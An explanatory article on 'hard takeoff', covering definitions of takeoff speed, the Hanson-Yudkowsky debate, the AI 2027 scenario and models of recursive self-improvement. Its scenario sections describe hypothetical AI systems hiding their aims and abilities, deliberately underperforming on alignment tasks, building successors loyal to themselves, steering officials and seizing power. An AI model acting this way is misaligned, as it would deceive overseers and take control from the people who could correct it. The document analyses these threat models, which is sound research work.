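# Hard takeoff: how AI could pass human ability very quickly, and why that might be undesirable

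## What a hard takeoff is

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical transition, over days to months, from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but they have often misunderstood each other because they use "takeoff", "fast" and "slow" each in several senses.

Takeoff is the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many authors call a hard takeoff a fast takeoff, in contrast to a slow or soft takeoff, which takes years or decades.

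Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI systems (to build up their abilities from large amounts of data) and then to run them. It matters for takeoff because an AI system is software, so the owner of a trained system can run as many copies as the available compute allows. A new human expert, by contrast, takes decades to raise and teach. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from speed, so a hard takeoff could end in an aligned or a misaligned superintelligence, but a short takeoff leaves people less time to find out which.

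Most authors think a hard takeoff would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly. It applies whether humans do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether a system edits its own files or builds a successor. The gains may also fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the narrower case in which recursive self-improvement makes progress accelerate rapidly, so a company could practise recursive self-improvement for years without causing one.

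### From Good to Bostrom

The core argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later work dates to 1965 or 1966. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. Good wanted such a machine to be built, and his abstract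 begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Good argued that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, but he didn't estimate how long that would take. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took as a premise that, past a critical point, self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this line as representative of the fast-takeoff view.

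Late that year Yudkowsky defended his picture against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long run of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts together with the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. ("Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.)

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and enter most industries once its costs are low enough to dominate them. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood very well how computer tools could help people build better ones. In 1968, Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer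 mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better.

Yudkowsky thought the difference was how directly a system's output feeds back into its own abilities. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, while an AI could rewrite its own thought processes. In *Hard Takeoff*, a December 2008 post, he argued that such a feedback loop should either stall quickly or keep accelerating. Improvement at a pace humans could comfortably follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

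At Jane Street, Hanson said the scenario had a small chance of happening and that somebody ought to be working on it. He said his dispute with Yudkowsky was about how likely it was.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the subject its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the fourth chapter, he asks how long it will take to get from a machine at the general human level to a radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, Bostrom pictured a curve that passes human level, then a "crossover", where the system's own work becomes the main driver of its further improvement, then the point where one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally strong superintelligence. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

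### Two ways to measure a takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long machines take to get from one level of ability to another, regardless of what else is happening in the world. A fast takeoff happens over "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours, or days", in a passage Luuk quotes from Bostrom's book. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

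The boundaries between these classes are imprecise. A three-week takeoff, for example, falls between "days" and "months" and so has no class. Other sources set different boundaries. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, puts minutes, days and months all under "hard takeoff", while Luuk counts anything up to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. A hard takeoff of days to months therefore includes Bostrom's longest fast takeoffs and his shortest moderate ones.

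In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output rather than a measure of intelligence. He predicted a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over some "complete 4 year interval" before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. If output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

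World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. That is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano is asking whether the world economy will spend some years growing several times faster than it does now before it starts growing dozens of times faster. "Complete" most naturally means that the four-year stretch must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every growing economy would pass the test, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year stretch in which it at least doubles.

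Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be very fast by ordinary standards. A world that goes from four-year doublings to one-year doublings within a few years would meet his definition, and someone living through it might well call it an explosion. He was also less confident in his view than the label "gradualist" implies. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

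Each measure has a weakness. It is hard to time a takeoff without an agreed start and finish, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, observes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Economists publish estimates of world output every year, but output may stay flat while AI's abilities grow. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for expecting this, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Governments can take years to approve a product such as a self-driving car, so an ability can exist long before it earns money. A capable AI with aims of its own might also hide how capable it is until hiding no longer served those aims.

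### Speed, jumps, location and timing

Much of the confusion about a hard takeoff comes from treating "fast" as one property, when it covers at least four separate questions. A person can answer them in almost any combination.

Speed is the length of the takeoff in calendar time, which is what Bostrom's classes and the term "hard takeoff" describe.

A takeoff can be fast without containing a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points beside it, but the descent would still be dangerous. People who follow Christiano often say "slow" when they mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this usage because a smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than a jumpy one, and tentatively predicts that it would.

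Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what people measure. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year from a tiny starting value, while observers can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but nobody at the time has a graph that shows this.

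Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about where a takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement", meaning that one team's system starts small and outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and places that trade with and copy each other. The 2011 debate was about this question. As Hanson recalled it, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

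Hanson accepted that growth can accelerate suddenly. He counted three past events (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry) in which the growth rate of the world economy rose a hundredfold or more in a very short time by historical standards. But he argued that the places where farming and industry began gained only a modest advantage from them. He guessed that farming spread about equally through the first farmers expanding and their neighbours copying them. Only the first humans displaced nearly everyone else, because groups at that time had little means of sharing what they knew. A takeoff could therefore be fast without putting any one group far ahead, and a single project could also pull ahead of everyone slowly, over twenty years.

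Timelines, finally, are about when the takeoff begins. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later has long timelines and believes in a hard takeoff. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now hold the opposite combination. They expect AGI within a few years but think it will then change the physical world very slowly. Still, she adds that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later, since the same feedback from AI to AI research operates before AGI arrives.

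### The road to AGI and the road beyond it

"A rapid transition to AGI" can mean that today's systems will soon become AGI, or that something much stronger will quickly follow AGI. Only the second is a takeoff in Bostrom's sense, but not all forecasters use the word that way.

The length of a takeoff depends on where one starts counting. According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within one further year. His forecast is therefore roughly four years from the 20% mark but at most one year from AGI, which is close to a hard takeoff and might be one. Alexander similarly describes Yudkowsky's position as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts.

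When a takeoff starts also depends on how strictly people define AGI. Cotra remarks that people with the very shortest timelines, a year or two, disproportionately have a milder sort of AGI in mind. If a developer declares AGI while its system still lacks some important human skills, the time from AGI to superintelligence will be longer, even if progress is no slower. A very strict definition shortens that time. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book pointed out that computers already beat people in speed and memory. By the time such a system's weakest ability reaches the human level, the system would be well beyond a human overall, so it could already be superintelligent when it first counts as AGI.

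### Two hard cases

Suppose first that AI improves smoothly, without a sudden breakthrough, and passes from AGI to superintelligence in eight months. This is a hard takeoff if the term means one that takes days to months. Bostrom would have called it moderate. It would be slow by Luuk's cut-offs, and people who use "slow" to mean "smooth" would also call it slow.

Applying Christiano's test requires knowing how much output grew in the years before the first one-year doubling. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example. Assume that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when human and AI output are each 1 unit, because the total rises from 2 units to 4 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total rose from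 about 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. That is slightly less than a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

The same calculation gives a different result if AI output grows tenfold each year. The first one-year doubling now begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, since the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the preceding four years, AI added about 12.5% to output, and with ordinary human growth the total rose by roughly a quarter. No four-year doubling came first, so the takeoff is fast. Both curves are smooth, and either could include the same eight months between AGI and superintelligence. They differ in how much work weaker AI systems had already taken on, which depends on how long those systems were in use as well as how good they were.

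In the reverse case, one developer's system goes from AGI to superintelligence in a week, but the economy hardly changes for the next five years. Perhaps regulators keep the system out of most industries, the developer confines it to a data centre, or it conceals what it can do. By Bostrom's definition the takeoff was fast, because it took only a week. Christiano's test can't classify it during those five years, because output is still doubling only every 25 years. The classification then depends on how deployment goes. If output grows at about 19% a year for four years, and so doubles, before it ever doubles in a single year, the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

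Cotra's preferred measure is closer to Christiano's than to Bostrom's. She proposes to track how fast physical technology advances once AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields. For each calendar year after that point, she would count how many years the same progress would have taken at the pace human researchers have kept up over the last two decades or so. In her account of the classic fast-takeoff view, AI systems first improve each other in software for some months, while that number barely changes. Then the world makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. Five years without such a jump in physical technology would contradict that view, however intelligent the AI had become.

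The two definitions suit different purposes. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* notes that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve alignment. The time between AGI and superintelligence is the better measure for that concern, since it is how long people have to test and correct a system before it outstrips them. Economic output is a better guide to how much warning the public and governments will get from what they can see around them. In the second case, the economic figures would give them no warning for five years, while the developer would have known within a week unless the system had deceived its makers too.

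## What a hard takeoff would look like

In the two best-known descriptions of a hard takeoff, the people building the system know far more about it than outsiders do. In the older one, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out before today's chatbots existed, a single project overtakes the rest of the world within days or weeks. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025, starts from AI companies like today's and spreads the takeoff over most of a year.

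### One project and little warning

Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence* begins with a project that builds a "seed AI", a system that can work on its own design. At first it is poor at AI research and its programmers supply nearly all the ideas, so it improves about as fast as any other software, and outsiders have little reason to take an interest.

In this scenario, an AI system becomes good enough at research to pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the pace of progress depends on how fast the system works instead of how fast its programmers do. Over days or weeks, the system goes from being good at AI research to better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and most of science. All of this can happen on computers the project already owns, so there is no construction or large chip order for a government to notice.

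Bostrom then supposed that the system has aims its makers never intended, and that it hides both its aims and its abilities until the project can no longer switch it off. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky suggested one way that software could then affect the physical world. A system that had worked out how proteins fold could email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, then pay or trick someone into mixing the vials they sent back. The resulting proteins would form a crude molecular machine, which the system could use to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

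A system that had no hidden aims and obeyed its makers could cross the same threshold just as quickly. The project's leaders might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In either case, outsiders would get almost no warning, because few people would bother to report on the weak system that existed before the threshold, and after it they would have only days or weeks to notice anything.

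### The stages of *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, and Alexander turned the group's draft into a readable story. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

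OpenBrain's strategy is to build AI that speeds up AI research. The authors measure the speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in ten weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn compute into ability. The authors attribute about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to extra compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

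The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Four milestones follow in the story. For each one, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the multiplier and how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or extra compute. Its median dates assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Research multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
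|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company can also run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including choosing what to study. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. A superintelligence exceeds the best human professionals by a similar margin in every intellectual task.

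In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, its superhuman coder. Together they match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times faster than without AI, because coding is just one part of research. The company must also choose which experiments to run and wait for them to finish on a limited supply of chips. By June progress is 10 times faster than without AI, and most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful left to add. In August it is 25 times faster. In September, 300,000 copies of a new system, Agent-4, think at about 50 times human speed and make a year's algorithmic progress every week.

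The multipliers largely determine the dates. To do four years of human work in the five months from March to August, OpenBrain needs an average multiplier of about 10, which is between the 5 and 25 in the table. The next 19 years of work take three months, which needs an average of 76. The last 95 years take one month, which needs about 1,140. The end is so quick because AI 2027 assumes multipliers far beyond any that people have observed.

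Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and their ranges are very wide. For the final step, their 80% range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

In the story, OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI, five months before it has superintelligence. Judged by that gap, the story describes a hard takeoff, though a much slower one than Yudkowsky's.

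### The two endings

By September there are signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. When the company's monitoring systems add random noise to copies of Agent-4, those copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using it. But China stole an earlier model in February, and its leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The story then splits on the committee's vote over whether to keep using Agent-4.

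In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could plausibly keep control. Politicians and executives keep their jobs, but they almost always do what Agent-5 recommends. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems design a joint replacement, Consensus-1. Their governments believe it will keep the peace, but its real purpose is to carry out a bargain between the two AIs. By mid-2030, Consensus-1 holds all power and no human controls it. It then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

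In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside alignment researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It then returns to a design that reasons in English, which people can read. The first such model has a multiplier of 20, down from Agent-4's 70. To protect the country's lead, the President closes the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the other ending.

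This superintelligence obeys only a small group of people. The enlarged Oversight Committee, which must approve any change to the AI's goals, has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some of those in charge consider seizing control for themselves, but nobody does. According to AI Futures Project, the committee uses its power largely for the good of the world. China's AI, which turns out to be misaligned, agrees to cooperate in return for a share of the resources in space. Most people become prosperous but have no say over the committee that made this possible.

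The authors prefer the decision to slow down, but they don't recommend the rest of that ending. In 2026 they published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario of what they think should happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work.

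### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project reviewed its own forecasts and estimated that AI progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story on quantitative measures. That figure averages the predictions by category, because almost half of them concern compute. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

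The story's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It put the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew almost exactly as fast as the model behind the story implied, but at only two thirds of the rate on the original graph, which contained an error.

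AI Futures Project found that the research multiplier, which matters most for a takeoff, was lower in reality than in its story. Its starting estimate had been too high. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project's estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of that year. When a reader suspected that it was underestimating the speed-up, it replied that it wished it had better data. Most available figures come from people's own impressions of how much AI helps them.

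If progress continues at 65% of the story's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence will run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would shift the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 and make it last two years instead of one. These dates are extrapolations and differ from the authors' personal forecasts. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median forecast was full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later.

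AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (summer 2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 is only weak evidence about its predicted takeoff. AI 2027 bases its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and AI begins to change the pace of research dramatically only in the scenario's account of 2027. The scenario could be right about the trends and wrong about the takeoff, or the reverse.

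### What outsiders would and would not see

Developers use their best models internally before they release them, so the public always sees a somewhat older system. The gap in ability between the two depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. Suppose a company releases each model three months after it starts using it. At the old pace, the public is three months of progress behind. If progress becomes ten times faster with the same delay, the public is behind by what would have been thirty months of progress at the old pace. To keep the gap at its original size, the company would have to cut the delay to about nine days, which would leave very little time for safety testing.

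If the multiplier is 10 as *AI 2027* defines it, those thirty months measure only algorithmic progress. Overall progress is about five times faster, so the public is about fifteen months behind in total. At September's multiplier of 50, a three-month delay would put the public more than twelve years behind in algorithmic progress, unless research reached its limits first.

The story shows how such a gap could open at a famous company. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release but still wants it for its own research. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. The British government has an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so Britain learns nothing. In July, four months after the company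 began using Agent-3, the public gets a cheaper and weaker version, which outside evaluators have had for one week. People first hear of Agent-4 through the October leak.

Outsiders in the story can follow the construction of data centres, AI's rising share of American electricity use, a stock market boom and a difficult job market for junior programmers. They can also test each product when it is released. But they can't observe the research multiplier or the internal evidence of misalignment, which they would need to tell a takeoff from an ordinary boom. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* accordingly dates the arrival of a superhuman coder to when a company develops one internally, so the milestone could pass without any announcement.

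The real delay might be shorter than three months. One reader of the authors' grading guessed from release dates that customers in early 2026 were getting the best coding systems only about a month late. Competition pushes companies to release quickly, and OpenBrain releases the weaker Agent-3 just after its rivals launch new models. But a company may gain more from using a model that makes research ten times faster than from selling it, and selling it uses compute the company could spend on its own work. If research moved at ten times the old pace, even a one-month delay would hide what used to be ten months of progress.

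### Common ground, guesses and early signs

In both the older scenario and *AI 2027*, AI research is the first ability that matters. The gains come mostly from better software, because new chips take too long to make. In both, one project does most of the decisive work, largely out of public view. Its AI hides aims that its makers didn't intend (in *AI 2027*, at least until the slowdown). The two scenarios differ most in how much happens beforehand. *AI 2027* has years of increasingly useful products, a government that knows a good deal, and a foreign rival close behind.

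Yudkowsky's guess that a small team would build the AI now looks the weakest, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue attracts notice. A large company can still keep its models secret, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The sharp threshold is also a guess, and *AI 2027* replaces it with a multiplier that climbs over about two years.

OpenBrain's dominance is a guess too. In the grading, the authors put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, instead of the three to nine they had imagined. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) retells the story with two strong American competitors one month behind OpenBrain. Outsiders might learn more in that version, because several companies would have something to announce or leak. Agent-4's goals are also one hypothesis among many, as the authors acknowledge, and so is its habit of thinking in a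 form people can't read. They write that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English.

In the older scenario, the public would see almost no signs beforehand. People inside the project might notice that the system was contributing a growing share of its own improvements, but economic figures and product releases could look ordinary until the system reached the threshold. Ordinary economic figures are therefore weak evidence against this scenario. A long period in which AI noticeably speeds up research at several companies, without any of them gaining a large lead, would be stronger evidence against it.

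*AI 2027* is easier to check. At the story's pace, the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion during 2026. By the end of that year, the research multiplier would reach 1.9, and AI would complete, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks. (A newer model from the same team requires tasks that take about a year for the same pace.) Signs that are harder to measure include a developer holding back its best model for its own research, a foreign state stealing a leading model, and governments demanding security clearances for AI staff. *AI 2027* predicted that, even with the figures for 2026, nobody could be very confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

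## How AI that improves AI could cause a hard takeoff

The multipliers in *AI 2027* rise because each AI system does more research than the one before it. Whether real progress would speed up in the same way depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI supplies more research labour, which speeds up the next improvement, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find.

### Effort against difficulty

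Bostrom expressed this contest as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives in the following form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The crossover is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. From then on, the effort grows as the system improves.

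Suppose effort rises in proportion to intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if difficulty falls, or if effort rises more than in proportion to intelligence.

Bostrom thought that AI might be easy to improve around the human level. For example, a system that had just learned to read well could quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it much more hardware. But developers already train weaker systems on much of the internet's text, with as much hardware as they can afford, so they may have used up both gains before any system reaches the human level.

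The ratio is also hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence and the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Each constant rise in Elo multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

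Recent models mostly avoid the problem by measuring how much AI labour a given amount of compute yields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a simplified case in which one AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. Four AGIs then need four and a half months to write the 18 papers for the doubling after that. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, because the number of papers needed per doubling triples each time while the number of AGIs only doubles.

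Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the calculated number of AGIs becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The doublings keep getting faster as long as each one takes fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

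### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation in 1995 that describes how research raises productivity, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI labour a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

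The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

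growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the amount of labour stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%. A fixed team of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress. Jones argued that technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has grown too.

AI can add research labour much faster than a human population can. If AI does all the research, then L = C · A, where C is the compute available for it. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research that the same computers can do. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

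growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. If compute is constant, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, slows when λ is smaller, and is exponential when they are equal.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. In Eth and Davidson's example, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes one and a half times as many. Before AI takes over the work, researchers can estimate r from the history of human research, but plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1.

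Ord instead uses r for the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt after AI labour has replaced human labour. That exponent is 1 + λ − β, called q here to avoid confusion. Both r and q exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and q is 1.1.

### Fast progress that is slowing down

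Suppose that compute stays constant and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. Under the equation, each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With λ at 0.6, three values of β give these results:

| β | r | q | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
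| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.5 months | 16.7 months |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that the efficiency of AI software has recently been doubling about every three months. It counts any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many AI workers. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take 30 months at the recent pace. They would take 7.5 months if progress accelerates and a little under 17 months if it slows down from the start. Even in the slowing case, where β is 0.75, progress stays faster than it has recently been until the twelfth doubling.

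So r shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but progress can still be fast when r is low if it starts fast. The starting speed depends on how much labour AI adds when it takes over the research. Eth and Davidson point out that training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Once training ends, a developer could use the same computers to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years probably many millions.

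The first systems that can do all AI research might not add much labour, because they might need a lot of compute for each task. If a system had to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would later reduce the compute needed.

Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the labour added. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In their simple model, having 30 times as many workers makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast, because the workers duplicate each other's work and have to share the compute for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5, which is a larger gain because faster thinking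 doesn't cause duplication. The total speed-up is about 15. The one-month first doubling in the table assumes a speed-up of only 3.

Ord makes a similar point about a speed-up that stays constant. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade's worth of ordinary AI progress would happen every year. He thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency isn't the same as superintelligence, however. Ord calls the process the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". The equation understates what might happen in one respect, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time. But it may also overstate the progress AI would make on some tasks. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer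 can check. Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that does well on tasks where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers.

### Generation time

If r is above 1, the equation predicts that software efficiency will become infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. In the example, with β at 0.5, the doublings shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into about 15 months. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real one. He treats it as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then, and looks for what would cause that.

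One important reason is that the feedback takes time. The equation assumes that every tiny gain immediately makes the researchers better. In practice, an AI system helps design a successor, which starts doing research only after the developer has trained it. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length.

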